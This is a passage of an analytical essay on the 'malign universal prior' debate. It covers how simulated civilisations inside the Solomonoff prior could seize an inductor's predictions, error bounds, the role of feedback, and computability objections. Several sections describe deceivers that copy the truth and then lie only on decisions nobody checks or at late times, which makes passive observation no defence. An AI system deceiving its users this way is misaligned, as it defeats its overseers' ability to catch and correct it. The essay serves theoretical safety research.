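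Xu compares this total with the data an inductor would have conditioned on before making an important decision. The data would have to show that somebody is using the prior, that the decision matters, and which universal machine is in use. Xu estimates that this takes a megabyte or more, but admits that the reasoning may be backwards. After conditioning, only programs of at least a million bytes remain. Specifying a universe with simulators takes very little of that length, which leaves the rest for details that would make its inhabitants care about this particular decision.

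A commenter objected that simulators compete with the direct hypothesis, not with the raw data, and that in an orderly universe the direct hypothesis is much shorter than the data. Xu answered that the megabyte was meant as the length of the shortest program for the data. That meets the objection as stated, but it also makes the megabyte irrelevant to comparing the two hypotheses. If no program for the data is shorter than a megabyte, the direct hypothesis and the simulator hypothesis are both at least that long, and only the difference in their lengths affects the odds. Even sixteen extra bytes reduce a program's weight by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

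### What forty bits can decide

Xu's guesses put the anthropic update at 30 or 40 bits. Ignoring universes that use an unsuitable universal machine accounts for 20 to 30 of these, and the other 10 come from the guess that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence.

The figures don't support Xu's conclusion that simulators quite likely control a non-trivial share of the prior. If the simulators otherwise choose streams as the prior would, they win only when their savings exceed *q* + *o* + *a*. Xu's central estimate for *q* + *o* is 128 bits, which leaves them almost 90 bits short at best. Even the bottom of Xu's range, 80 bits, is twice the largest saving.

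A saving of 40 bits could decide the contest only if the simulators' universe were extraordinarily simple. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine with two to four states might be enough for their universe. A two-symbol machine with $n$ states has $2n$ table entries, each with $4n$ possible values (two symbols to write, two directions to move and $n$ next states). There are therefore $8^4 = 2^{12}$ machines with two states and $16^8 = 2^{32}$ with four, so the physics would take 12 to 32 bits. If it takes 32, the saving leaves only 8 bits for a controllable output rule and for the chance that nobody bothers. The saving leaves 28 bits if the physics takes 12, which might be enough.

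However, Xu's two factors may cover only part of the anthropic update. They account for universes and decisions, but a program can read its output from any rock or stray atom. Almost none of these inform a decision of any kind, and simulators ignore the ones that don't. How many bits this saves depends on how many it takes to find an inductor's data among everything else in a universe, which Steiner set out to estimate.

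### The lexical update

The larger of Xu's two factors is called "the lexical update", the advantage simulators get from inferring which universal machine an inductor uses. The pseudonymous writer interstice published a post on it in January 2020.

The laws of our world may be short in one formal language while the prior that we happen to write down is based on another. Call the second language $U'$. Simulators who can influence us at all can take for granted that we use $U'$, so they don't need any bits to say so. A reply under interstice's post sets out the saving as a product of probabilities. To reach our data from our world, a direct account multiplies three of them:

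1. the chance that somebody in the world is making important predictions;
2. the chance that this somebody uses $U'$ to make them;
3. the chance of being us, given that somebody is using $U'$.

The simulators also have to find our world, but after that they need only the third factor. With Xu's guesses, the first factor is worth 10 bits and the second 20 to 30.

Interstice first thought that the simulators would need extra bits to adopt our standard of importance as well as to locate our world, but the reply changed interstice's mind. Interstice then tested the simulators' advantage against a stronger alternative, a version of the direct-sampling hypothesis. Suppose a short program takes two languages and lists every place where someone uses the second as a universal prior, weighted by the effect on worlds that are simple in the first. Anyone who runs this program must supply both languages.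 Simulators need bits for the first, because something has to make them care about worlds like ours, but they need none for the second. They save the length of a description of $U'$ written in $U'$, which may be long or short depending on the machine, like the interpreter in Christiano's objection to direct sampling.

All these lengths would change if the inductor switched machines. The predictions of different universal priors converge, but we can't infer from this which of two programs is shorter on the inductor's machine.

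### Steiner's estimate

Steiner imagines an inductor trying to explain a lifetime of its observations, which is about $10^{16}$ bits (eighty years at ten million bits a second). A program that described the Earth directly would not compress them, because the Earth has about $10^{51}$ electrons and writing down their state would take about $10^{51}$ bits. A program that simulates the whole universe from a simple beginning is far shorter.

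That program still has to find the inductor. Steiner treats the inductor as a computer with a simple architecture and complicated memories. The program describes the architecture, then gives a code that distinguishes this computer from all the others of the same design, so it doesn't have to spell out the memories. The simulators' program has corresponding parts.

| Entry | Direct hypothesis | Simulator hypothesis |
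|---|---|---|
| Universe | Perhaps a few hundred bits | About the same, for a universe with unlimited computing power and an obvious system of coordinates |
| Reading rule | Under a few thousand bits for a simple computer, about $10^8$ for a human being | Similar, perhaps somewhat shorter |
| Picking out the inductor | Probably far more than the other two entries | The bits for our universe, plus a code for this inductor among all those in it who use the prior |

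The figure for a human being is the amount of functional DNA. The third entry in the direct column is hard to estimate, but Steiner thinks it is very large because of quantum mechanics. If every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, each random click of a Geiger counter doubles the number of histories a listener might have had. A person who listens for a few years can accumulate $10^8$ bits.

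One commenter thought the code would be much shorter. The observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ of the smallest meaningful volumes and has lasted about $10^{62}$ of the smallest meaningful intervals. Specifying a volume takes roughly 615 bits and specifying an interval takes 206, so about 820 bits are enough for any place and time. Steiner agreed that this works in a classical universe, but said that in a quantum universe the program must also specify the branch.

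The same commenter doubted the first entry on the simulators' side, expecting a universe with more accessible computing power to need a longer description. Steiner replied with a very short program that runs every other program. It runs the first for one step, then the first and second for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so that it eventually reaches any step of any program. The commenter agreed that the program is short but objected that it is appallingly slow, and that the simulators' computations have to finish before anyone reads the result. Steiner's example shows that a short program can contain unlimited computation, but not that the inhabitants could access it in time.

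### How rare the inductor has to be

Steiner judges the universes about equally complex and the reading rules not very different, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the third entry. If the prior is used only once in our entire universe, the simulators win easily, because they need hardly any bits beyond those for the universe itself, while the direct hypothesis has to pick the inductor out of all similar computers. If everyone like the inductor has used the prior, the codes within our universe are equally long, and the simulators lose because they also have to describe a second universe. An inductor who is unusual in some way that interests the simulators is in danger again. Steiner's example is the first person in a universe to find a device that computes the prior and use it for a crucial decision, especially someone who has never heard these arguments and will trust the answer.

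Steiner therefore concluded, with about 85% confidence, that the prior is malign for important decisions, contrary to the intuition about pigeonholes. Steiner's main doubt was that someone might find a clever way to write physics from the observer's point of view that made the direct hypothesis shorter.

Let $N$ be the number of computers like the inductor across all branches of the universe, and $K$ the number of them that use the prior. The direct hypothesis needs $\log_2 N$ bits to pick out the inductor and the simulators need $\log_2 K$, so the simulators save $\log_2(N/K)$ bits. If the reading rules are equally long, the simulators' hypothesis is shorter only if this saving exceeds the bits needed to specify their own universe. If that takes 300 bits, this argument needs fewer than one in $10^{90}$ of these computers to use the prior. One user among a hundred billion, roughly the number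 of humans who have ever lived, would save only 37 bits.

Quantum branching makes $N$ enormous, but it may increase $K$ nearly as much. Suppose the inductor's data include a million bits of quantum noise. Then $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ versions of the inductor, each with different noise, are using the prior. Both hypotheses need a million bits to specify which version this is, so the noise gives neither an advantage. Branching helps the simulators only through branches where the inductor does not exist or does not use the prior. Those may be nearly all the branches if it takes a freak accident for anyone to obtain such a device, but if building one is a normal stage in a civilisation's development, the saving could be far below 300 bits.

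The assumption of equal reading rules matters at least as much. Christiano argued in the dispute over cameras and beacons that simulators can broadcast in a place that is much easier to read than a camera. Suppose the direct hypothesis needs 2,000 bits for the inductor's architecture and the simulators need 100 for a beacon. The difference of 1,900 bits would be several times what is needed to specify the simulators' universe, however common users of the prior were. Steiner's numbers therefore make the case for malignity look more delicate than Christiano thinks it is because Steiner judged by eye that the reading rules were equal.

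### Pi and the camera

The simulators' prospects also depend on which stream the inductor is predicting. Suppose it is predicting the digits of pi, which a 100-bit program can compute on its machine. The simulators' total is at least *q* + *o*, because *a* and *r* are never negative. If *q* + *o* is 128 bits, as Xu's central estimate implies, the simulators are at least 28 bits behind, a factor of more than 250 million, even if every civilisation takes part and broadcasts nothing but pi. If *q* + *o* is 80 bits, the bottom of Xu's range, they would have to devote at least one broadcast in a million to pi to match the 100-bit program.

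The camera has no short program. Locating and reading it may take the direct hypothesis hundreds or thousands of bits, which gives the simulators enough bits to specify a universe, a beacon and a choice of target. As one commenter told Xu, the direct hypothesis is at a disadvantage because we cannot read the data straight off the program that produces our universe, not because our universe is complicated. An inductor is therefore safest with questions that have a precise mathematical definition, but most questions about the world, like the one about the camera, lack such a definition.

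The contrast also helps in assessing the objection that a program needs extra length to turn malign, which Xu calls "malign implies complex". The objection is correct for programs that have the change written into them. Suppose the program for pi is given an extra instruction to print false digits from some point onwards. Specifying an arbitrary point among the first million digits takes about 20 bits, so the altered program has roughly a millionth of the original's weight, or less. Altering the direct hypothesis for the camera in the same way carries the same penalty.

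Simulators avoid the altered program's 20-bit penalty because their plan to lie is not part of the program's text. They still lose some weight, since not every civilisation that has copied the stream will choose this moment to lie. If one in ten does, the false continuation has 3.3 bits less weight than the simulators have in total. For pi this hardly matters, because the simulators are already outweighed. For the camera, a good record of prediction is therefore weak evidence against them, because the honest and dishonest civilisations have produced the same record up to now.

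Even a stream that nothing depends on may attract simulators of another kind. In a section Xu labels as speculation, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers beings who simply want to predict well. They might outdo other programs on such streams, and they would have no obvious reason to lie. Xu wonders whether they might still do harm by making our world more predictable, but puts little trust in guesses about what such beings want.

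### Why Steiner calls it a curiosity

Steiner concluded that the prior is malign but thought this mattered very little, because nobody has a device that computes it. One commenter under Xu's post calculated that if every atom in the universe checked one program in each smallest meaningful interval of time until the heat death of the universe, the search would cover about $10^{250}$ programs. That is enough to try every program of up to about 800 bits, but it leaves no time to run any of them properly.

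Steiner doesn't expect approximations to have this problem either. Practical learning methods, such as training a neural network of fixed size, give no weight to hypotheses that they cannot simulate. A reasoner could try to predict what the simulators would do without running their programs, but Steiner thinks this is close to hopeless. Beings in a simple universe need not have simple desires, and Steiner considers our own universe a simple one. It is also usually unclear how a string of bits would serve those desires in the long run. Steiner allows for exceptions. For example, if someone built a bomb that could destroy the universe and wired it to go off when the device printed a 1, we could perhaps expect most simulators to print a 0.

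Kosoy is much more worried in the review of Xu's post that discusses bridge rules. A sufficiently intelligent reasoner could study the whole distribution of simple universes and the civilisations that arise in them, a subject Kosoy calls "metacosmology". It could then estimate what simulators tend to want without simulating any particular universe or predicting any simulator in detail. Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on a reasoner being too weak to do this, because the protection would disappear as the reasoner improved. Christiano, replying to another review of the same post, was closer to Steiner about the practical stakes. He thought the malignity of the universal prior was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, but for a different reason from Steiner's. The trouble arises when an inductor is much weaker than the agents inside its own prior, and he thought people should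 avoid that situation anyway.

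## The objection that enough data removes the problem

The hypotheses being compared have all predicted everything correctly so far. Simulators who want to influence a decision must eventually predict something false, and if the inductor then receives the true data, their hypothesis loses weight. John Wentworth based an objection on this in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* for LessWrong's 2020 Review, in which forum members reassessed that year's posts. Solomonoff induction has a guaranteed limit on its total prediction error. Wentworth thought this was a strong reason to suspect an error in Christiano's argument, even before finding the faulty step.

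### The guarantee

The guarantee measures error by log loss. If the inductor gives probability $q$ to the bit that arrives, its loss is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The loss is one bit when $q$ is 1/2 and about 10 bits when $q$ is 0.001.

Suppose that a program of length $K$ bits computes the true probabilities of the data, written $\mu$. The universal prior gives this program a weight of $2^{-K}$, so for every string $x$

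$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x)$$

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \le K$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before $x_t$. The left side is the inductor's excess loss, which is its total loss minus the loss of someone who knew the true program from the start. The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so the excess loss never exceeds $K$ bits (up to a small constant), however long the stream goes on.

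The proof assumes only that some program generates the data, not that the observations are independent or that the future resembles the past. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for worlds without chance events, in which the probabilities that the inductor gives to wrong bits add up to at most $K \ln 2$, or about $0.69K$. Because this sum is finite, the probabilities must shrink towards zero as the data grows, so the inductor's predictions converge on the truth.

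Simulators who keep deviating therefore lose their weight. Suppose they outweigh the direct hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, and their program gives the next bit of the camera's stream a probability of 0.001. When the bit arrives, Bayes' rule divides their weight by 1,000 relative to the direct hypothesis, and the two are equal. If they deviate in the same way again, they are behind by 1,000 to 1.

Wentworth thought this also ruled out the trade that Xu described, because the guarantee covers each computable world separately, including the ones the simulators target. In the long run, no computable method predicts any of those worlds better than the universal prior, so the simulators have "zero degrees of freedom to use for influence". If we give the inductor enough data before asking it for anything, the problem should disappear. Wentworth added that we never know how much is enough, because nobody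 can compute the constant.

### How much error it allows

Suppose the true program is a million bits long. Each time the inductor gives what actually happens a probability of 0.001, it uses up about 10 bits of the million-bit allowance, so the guarantee allows about 100,000 such errors. If the true program is 500 bits long, the length in the ledger's invented example, the guarantee still allows 50. The simulators may need only one error, if it persuades the inductor's users to run a program that serves them.

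The figure of 100,000 exaggerates what simulators can do, because most of a million bits of excess loss would come from the inductor learning ordinary facts about its world. We can get a tighter limit by restarting the proof at a later time, with the direct hypothesis's current share of the weight, $w$, in place of $2^{-K}$. From then on, the excess loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. If only the two hypotheses remain and the simulators lead by 1,000 to 1, the limit is about 10 bits, so the simulators can cause one error of that size, which eliminates their lead.

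The table shows roughly how many errors of each size different allowances permit.

| Allowance in bits | Truth given 10% | Truth given 0.1% | Truth given one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 400 | 120 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

The guarantee thus limits how often simulators can deceive the inductor about things it later observes, but it doesn't prevent the first deception.

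Past data can reduce the allowance further. Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the errors made after the first $n$ observations. It depends on how many bits it takes to describe the true program given those observations, plus the bits needed to describe $n$. Their example is a stream that repeats one complicated image of a million bits. At the start the allowance is about a million bits, but once the inductor has seen the image, a program only needs an instruction to keep repeating it, so very few errors can follow.

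This limit holds however large the simulators' lead is. The universal prior also contains programs that reproduce the record in the shortest way, even if that way goes through the simulators, and then switch to correct predictions. If such a switch takes 60 bits to describe, simulators with a 400-bit lead can cause about six errors at the 0.1% level instead of 40. But the camera is a harder case than the image. Its record fits the direct hypothesis and the simulators equally well, so a program that already has the record still needs bits to specify which explanation to follow, and ten bits are enough to allow one error.

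### Patience

A limit on total error also doesn't show how likely any particular prediction is to be wrong. Rathmanner and Hutter give a separate bound for streams generated by a deterministic program. The probability of a wrong $n$th bit is at most $C \cdot 2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest description of $n$ and $C$ depends on the complexity of the world. Oddly, this means that an inductor that has seen only ones assigns a higher probability to a zero after exactly 1,000,000 of them than after 982,093, because the first number has a shorter description.

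If $C$ is as large as $2^{40}$, the bound is empty until $n$ takes more than 40 bits to describe. For a typical number, that means waiting until about the trillionth observation, and it takes far longer for round numbers. Simulators would do best to strike at moments that are easy to describe. (Such moments become scarcer as a stream goes on, which is why Wyeth expects interventions to become rarer.)

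Attackers lose nothing by waiting, as long as they copy the truth accurately in the meantime. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* observes that each deviation the inductor sees penalises the malicious hypothesis. The commenter therefore expects attackers to diverge from the truth only at late times, so a long period of passive observation would be no defence. Even if the inductor's users have seen no deviations, they cannot tell whether they have collected enough data.

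### Worlds that depend on the inductor

Wentworth did not conclude that the universal prior is safe to use. The guarantee assumes that a program generates the data, but no program can compute the universal prior. If the world's behaviour depends on the inductor's output, there may be no program that generates the data, and then the proof would not apply.

Wentworth's clearest example is an environment that contains a copy of the inductor. The environment uses the copy to compute which bit the inductor assigns a higher probability, then outputs the other one. The inductor never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per observation. After a million and one observations, its total loss exceeds the maximum possible if the true program were a million bits long, and it keeps growing.

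Two less contrived examples involve ordinary feedback. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, combines Solomonoff induction with reward seeking, and its actions affect what it observes next. Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine, can make its predictions come true because people act on them. In such cases the guarantee no longer rules out a takeover by simulators.

Most uses that would interest simulators are of this kind, since simulators target predictions that somebody will act on. Wentworth therefore presumed that the malignity carries over to realistic uses. He concluded that Solomonoff induction is malign in particular settings, and that the presence of simulators among the hypotheses is not enough to make it so. We therefore can't study the simulators separately from what the inductor is for and how its output affects the world.

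Wentworth also argued that researchers already knew Solomonoff induction works badly in worlds that contain the reasoner, and that they need a better theory of such worlds for many other reasons. If simulators cause trouble only where Solomonoff induction was already known to fail, a better theory should remove that trouble without any special effort. He suggested that infra-Bayesianism, the research programme behind Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, might be such a theory, but he had not studied it enough to be confident.

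### Decisions that nobody checks

Christiano replied that malign behaviour follows if some important decisions never receive feedback and the simulators can recognise those decisions. The simulators can then predict accurately everywhere else and make false predictions only on those decisions. The guarantee counts only losses on bits that arrive, so the simulators can make any number of false predictions without penalty if nobody compares them with the truth.

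Suppose an inductor's users are choosing between two plans and ask it to predict the results of each. The simulators prefer plan A, so they predict A's results correctly and predict a disaster under plan B. The users choose A, its results match the prediction, and the simulators lose no weight because the prediction about B is never tested.

This example also fits Wentworth's description, because the prediction determines which plan is carried out. But a theory that let the inductor represent itself correctly would not show what would have happened under plan B. Christiano likewise did not see how handling self-reference would solve the problem. The problem seemed identical to him if Solomonoff induction was replaced with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about machines that consult it. He also thought that a creature in a computable universe would be vulnerable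 if it used mathematical reasoning to estimate features of the universal prior. This is a good answer to Wentworth's stronger claim, since neither of Christiano's assumptions involves self-reference.

Feedback can come too late to help. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use an inductor to predict what somebody in a sealed room will say after thinking for a year. When the year is up, the real answer arrives and the inductor gives less weight to any simulators who lied, but by then the users may have acted on a manipulative message. Christiano agreed that the prior's malignity would not matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

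Wentworth thought that Christiano's account in terms of feedback identified the central issue better than the review had, but he gave less importance to catastrophes and to the timing of feedback. In his view, the problem depends on whether we can tell which decision is correct in every class of cases that a simulator could recognise. If we can, we can build training data that removes the simulators' influence before we ask for any output. A reply pointed out that we also have to find the relevant cases. We could search for them in advance or correct mistakes as they occur, but correction doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal.

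An inductor could look for such cases itself by stopping to ask whenever hypotheses with enough weight disagree. Each answer would give feedback where the simulators planned to deviate, which would reduce their lead. Kosoy considered such confidence thresholds promising for a theory without bridge rules, where the simulators no longer have an astronomical advantage. The threshold has to be low enough to include the direct hypothesis, but Kosoy warned that an inductor that stops for every tiny conflict would never do anything else. Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough. He estimated that the method fails once simulators hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the direct hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of theirs.

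### Why it may rarely matter

Christiano thought that the prior's malignity would seldom matter in practice, because people should avoid being much weaker than the agents inside their own prior anyway. He argued that people who use an inductor are trying to be as smart as they can with the computing power they have. If the inductor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than they are, they have used that power terribly. Deleting the malign hypotheses would not fix this, because it would leave the users even less capable.

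Kosoy objected that an inductor wastes nothing if it only reasons about the simulators instead of running them. Christiano agreed that this is better, but it still seemed bad to him to learn about the world by working out how other agents reason about it when one could learn the same lessons directly. His argument gives people a reason to build better reasoners, but it offers little protection to anyone who ends up with an inductor weaker than the agents it is thinking about.

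### Induction with cut-offs

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so its guarantee would be more useful if it applied to something a computer could run. In a 2025 comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant proposed induction over all programs of some fixed length $N$, each run for at most time $T$ and given equal starting weight.

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives an error bound for induction of this kind, with an added limit on memory. Shorter programs still have an advantage, because a program that needs only $K$ bits can be followed by any string of $N - K$ unused bits. Its $2^{N-K}$ versions are a fraction $2^{-K}$ of all $2^N$ programs, which is the weight it would have in the universal prior, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The inductor's total loss exceeds that of any $K$-bit program that runs within the limits by at most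 $K$ bits.

The result is weaker than Solomonoff's because the true program may be too slow to include. The inductor then competes only with the best predictor that is fast enough to include, and that predictor's errors add to the allowance with every observation. If the predictor gives each correct bit of a predictable stream a probability of 99%, it loses 14,500 bits over a million observations. A deceiver that was otherwise perfect could match that score while giving the truth a probability of 0.001 about 1,450 times.

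A second participant in the thread was not reassured by the bound. They argued that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes so much computation. The inductor would search a vast number of programs until it found one that worked, perhaps a more efficient induction algorithm with goals of its own. The first participant was content with any computable predictor that worked well, and pointed out that most science outside particle physics also consists of approximations that need little computation. When the second participant asked how anyone could know that the program it found had no goals, the first cited the error bound.

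The sceptic believed that such error bounds were asymptotic or held only on average, and offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why they rule out deceivers. The first participant replied that this bound limits the total expected error over all data points. The sceptic already knew of the bound, and answered that a deceiver with an excellent average record stays well below it and can choose carefully when to make false predictions. The deceiver could also make them about options that nobody was likely to choose.

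The first participant was right that the bound applies to any amount of data, but the sceptic was right about what it permits. A cut-off with a short enough time limit would also exclude Christiano's simulators, because a program would have no time to evolve a civilisation, but it would not exclude a program that contains a small, fast reasoner from the start. The sceptic thought that many kinds of inductor have shorter descriptions than even a moderately complex world. If so, a reasoner could still take fewer bits to specify than the process that really generates the data, as Mikulik's clarification assumes.

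## The objection that no one inside a computer can target an uncomputable prior

Inductors need cut-offs because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Simulators live inside computer programs, so they can't carry it out either. Nostalgebraist had not seen this fact mentioned explicitly in other discussions, and based an objection on it in August 2024. Christiano's simulators search other worlds for people who make important decisions with the universal prior, and nostalgebraist asked what kind of world could contain such people.

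The people using the prior might live in a world that allows hypercomputation, which is computation beyond the power of any ordinary computer. They could then use the exact universal prior, but the simulators couldn't simulate them. Or they might live in a computable world, which the simulators could simulate, but where people can use only a computable substitute for the prior. nostalgebraist thought the argument had to mean computable worlds, but Christiano's conclusion is about the exact prior. The simulators affect the exact prior just by living in a short program, but they can't work out which effects they want. They may be able to work that out for a computable substitute, but nobody has shown that they can affect one. If this is right, the simulators can't tell which streams are worth copying, so they lose the anthropic update and *r* becomes too large for them to win.

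But a world can be uncomputable in only one respect. One commenter imagined an ordinary universe in which an app appears on somebody's phone and, given any file, predicts how it would continue according to its simplest explanation. Everything before the app's first answer is computable. Simulators could run this world up to that point and find out who is asking, what data they have entered and what depends on the answer. They couldn't compute the answer, but they could follow one history in which its first bit is a 0 and another in which it is a 1. The number of histories doubles with each further bit, so the method soon takes a great deal of computation.

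### Estimates without error bars

Another commenter replied that ordinary computers can use the universal prior in a fairly clear sense, because it is lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can print a series of estimates that never decrease and converge on the true value. Such a program can estimate $M(x)$ by running all programs in turns, as Steiner's very short program does, and adding each program's weight to the total once its output begins with $x$.

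We can't tell from the total how much weight is still missing. Suppose that after a million rounds, the programs that continue the data with a 0 have a combined weight of $2^{-12}$, and those that continue it with a 1 have $2^{-15}$. The estimated odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a 0. But one 5-bit program hasn't printed anything yet. If it eventually prints the data followed by a 1, it adds $2^{-5}$, and the odds become about 128 to 1 in favour of a 1. No general method can rule this out, because no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever print anything. nostalgebraist thought lower semicomputability was of little use because the estimate at any finite time could be arbitrarily bad and its user couldn't know.

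Predictions are even harder to approximate than the totals, because the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two totals, and the ratio can go up or down when both rise. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) classes such predictions as limit computable, which means that a program's estimates converge on them, but possibly at no computable rate.

The commenter also mentioned that anyone can sample from the prior by feeding coin flips to a universal machine, but agreed that samples don't provide the conditional probabilities an inductor needs. To predict the camera's next bit by sampling, you would have to wait for a sample that reproduced the camera's entire record. If the record has a prior probability of $2^{-500}$, that takes about $2^{500}$ samples.

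### A world that simulates itself

Suppose, then, that the simulators look for people who use a computable substitute. The simulators can influence it only if the programs it runs include their own. nostalgebraist described what a simulation of such people would have to contain:

1. The simulators' program runs their whole universe.
2. A computer in that universe runs a second universe.
3. Somebody in the second universe uses the substitute, which runs a great many programs.
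4. One of these is the simulators' own program, and the sequence starts again.

Every round is slower than the one before, because each universe also has to run galaxies and other things that have nothing to do with the simulation. Let $E$ be the number of ticks before life evolves and the simulation begins, and suppose it then takes $s$ ticks of the simulators' universe to advance the copy by one tick. At time $t$ the copy has reached

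$$\frac{t-E}{s}$$

which is always less than $t$. If the substitute reads the simulators' output at time $R$, they see this happen in their simulation at time $E + sR$. With $E$ at 10 billion years, $s$ at 1,000 and $R$ at 15 billion years, they see it about 15 trillion years into their history. By then it is far too late to choose what the substitute reads. A world that simulates itself never catches up with itself, so nobody in it can look up their own next action.

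nostalgebraist allowed that the simulators might reason ahead of the simulation. They could guess, for example, that people who have read a channel once will read it again. Deciding what to broadcast would be much harder, since it would mean forecasting the distant future of somebody else's world.

The slowdown prevents simulators from watching their own manipulation succeed, but they may not need to. The camera's data and the pending decision exist in the second universe before anyone there runs the substitute. Simulators can stop their simulation at that moment, choose a continuation and broadcast it, so step 4 never happens inside their computer. The user's computer must then be powerful enough to run the simulators' universe up to the broadcast. Later data are harder to copy, because they may depend on the answers to earlier questions. A commenter pointed out that simulators can also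 avoid the loop if the users only reason about the prior without running its programs, because simulators can simulate that quick reasoning without simulating themselves.

### Users in a hurry

nostalgebraist also argued that practical substitutes differ from the exact prior in a consistent direction. A usable method has to answer in a finite time, so it must penalise slow programs, if only by cutting them off. Its designers may go further and use a speed prior, which prefers fast programs even among those they are willing to wait for. Then, if they have to shorten the list of programs, the ones they drop will mostly be slow ones that they didn't want to run anyway.

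The simulators expect people to use a substitute because it is practical, but a practical method gives little weight to a program that runs a whole universe before it prints anything useful. nostalgebraist concluded that beings in computable universes can influence the universal prior but can't reason about it well enough to exploit that influence. nostalgebraist also concluded that they can reason about something like the speed prior but can't influence it.

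How much weight the simulators lose depends on the penalty for running time. If a prior deducts one bit for every doubling of running time, and the simulators' program takes a trillion times as many steps as the direct hypothesis, it loses about 40 bits more than the direct hypothesis does. On Xu's guesses, that would cancel the whole anthropic update, but a lead of several hundred bits would survive. A strict time limit could exclude both hypotheses, as it can in cut-off induction. Only much faster programs would then remain, and the argument about simulated universes would be little help in predicting which of them wins.

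One commenter denied that every method of induction favours fast computation, and gave physics as a counterexample, since physicists accept a theory without first asking how long a computer would take to simulate every particle.

Another participant considered an agent that uses the prior to work out which universe it is in. The physicist Max Tegmark has speculated that reality consists of all computable universes, distributed according to something like the universal prior. If so, a slow universe is as common as a fast one with an equally short program. The agent would have to take this into account however little computing power it had, so a preference for fast programs would make its answer worse.

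A third participant thought users become vulnerable as their computing power grows and their approximations improve. Programs whose inhabitants plant messages contribute nothing to an approximation that is too weak to run them. But they do contribute if somebody in a universe with dramatically more computing power runs the approximation for long enough.

### Steering a search from inside

nostalgebraist saw a more general idea behind the arguments about slowdown and speed. Suppose a search works through a collection of things, and you are one of them. It is hard to see how you alone could reason about the whole search well enough to steer it. If you could, whoever was running the search might as well delete everything else and consult you. Christiano's argument therefore needs a gap between the power it takes to use a prior and the power it takes to understand the prior well enough to control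 it.

A commenter thought that such gaps were extremely common, and compared the simulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals officials will use to decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a second government and hiring copies of all ten. But the commenter accepted that a malign program has to predict more efficiently than the inductor that contains it. Such a program therefore couldn't exploit an inductor that made the best possible use of its computing power, though the algorithms people actually build seldom do.

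Someone objected that the other nine experts can make the same guesses, so each expert must predict nine people who are predicting everyone else. Only an expert who knew they were much better than the rest could steer the decision. The commenter answered that even this exception would show steering is possible. In any case, the experts are playing an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, and people can play such games well.

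Another participant suggested that simulators might predict other civilisations from their circumstances, without simulating any minds. In the participant's analogy, several people each receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. Anyone who is good at geometry and knows what kind of facts each person has can work out who can find the exact volume and who can only give upper and lower limits. This method works only if everyone is perfectly skilled, because mistakes depend on the details of how each person thinks. The participant called the idea speculative and knew of no proof that it would work for simulators.

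Simulators could use abstract reasoning of this kind to work out which sorts of civilisation consult a prior, and about what, but not to work out the exact history they need to copy a camera's record.

### Boundary layers

The commenter who compared simulators to experts also defended idealised models. Theorists often work out an ideal case and then adjust for the most important ways in which reality differs. Computer scientists, for example, predict how long a program will take by analysing its worst case, and learn to recognise when this is too pessimistic. The simulators will make their approximation to the universal prior as good as they can, so we can start by assuming it is good.

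nostalgebraist replied that some idealisations go badly wrong however small the neglected effect is. Air has a little viscosity, and this produces a boundary layer, a thin region next to a solid surface where the air behaves differently from the rest. The layer around an aeroplane wing is a tiny part of the surrounding air, but engineers can't predict the forces on the wing without it. Less viscosity makes the layer thinner without removing it. With no viscosity at all, the layer disappears, and the theory predicts that a ball moving steadily through the air meets no resistance.

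Mathematicians call such problems singular. A simple case is the equation

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the only solution is 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, one solution is close to 1 and another is close to −1,001. Reducing $\varepsilon$ moves the second solution further away, but it exists for every positive $\varepsilon$. Someone who studied only the case of zero would not know about it.

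nostalgebraist suspected that the simulators' problem is singular too. In the ideal case, the prior contains programs whose inhabitants consult that very same prior, so the loop closes after one step. If the inhabitants have only an approximation, the prior they study differs from the one that contains them. The beings inside their approximation may have to use a coarser one, and so on down. To find out what happens at the top, we need to know whether this series settles down and whether small errors become large ones along the way. nostalgebraist had no idea, and also doubted that the errors were small to begin with, since no computer can approximate an uncomputable prior as closely as it likes.

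The commenter agreed that this was the crux, but guessed that the problem was probably not singular, because coarser models often suffice at deeper levels. For example, a chess program has to model an opponent who is modeling the program, and so on, and it can't follow this to the end. Yet a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of the game, plays quite well if it treats moves in the deeper layers as random.

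Two simple games show how either side could be right. In the first, two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 120 minus the total quantity they sell. Each firm's best quantity is half the difference between 120 and its rival's quantity. Suppose a firm considers what its rival expects it to do, and so on through six layers, with a wild guess of 100 at the deepest. The successive best replies are 10, 55, 32.5, 43.75, 38.1 and 40.9. Each layer halves the error, so the replies approach 40, the only consistent answer.

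The second game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If we guess heads at the deepest layer, the reply at the top is heads or tails depending only on the number of layers, so adding more layers never makes the reply converge.

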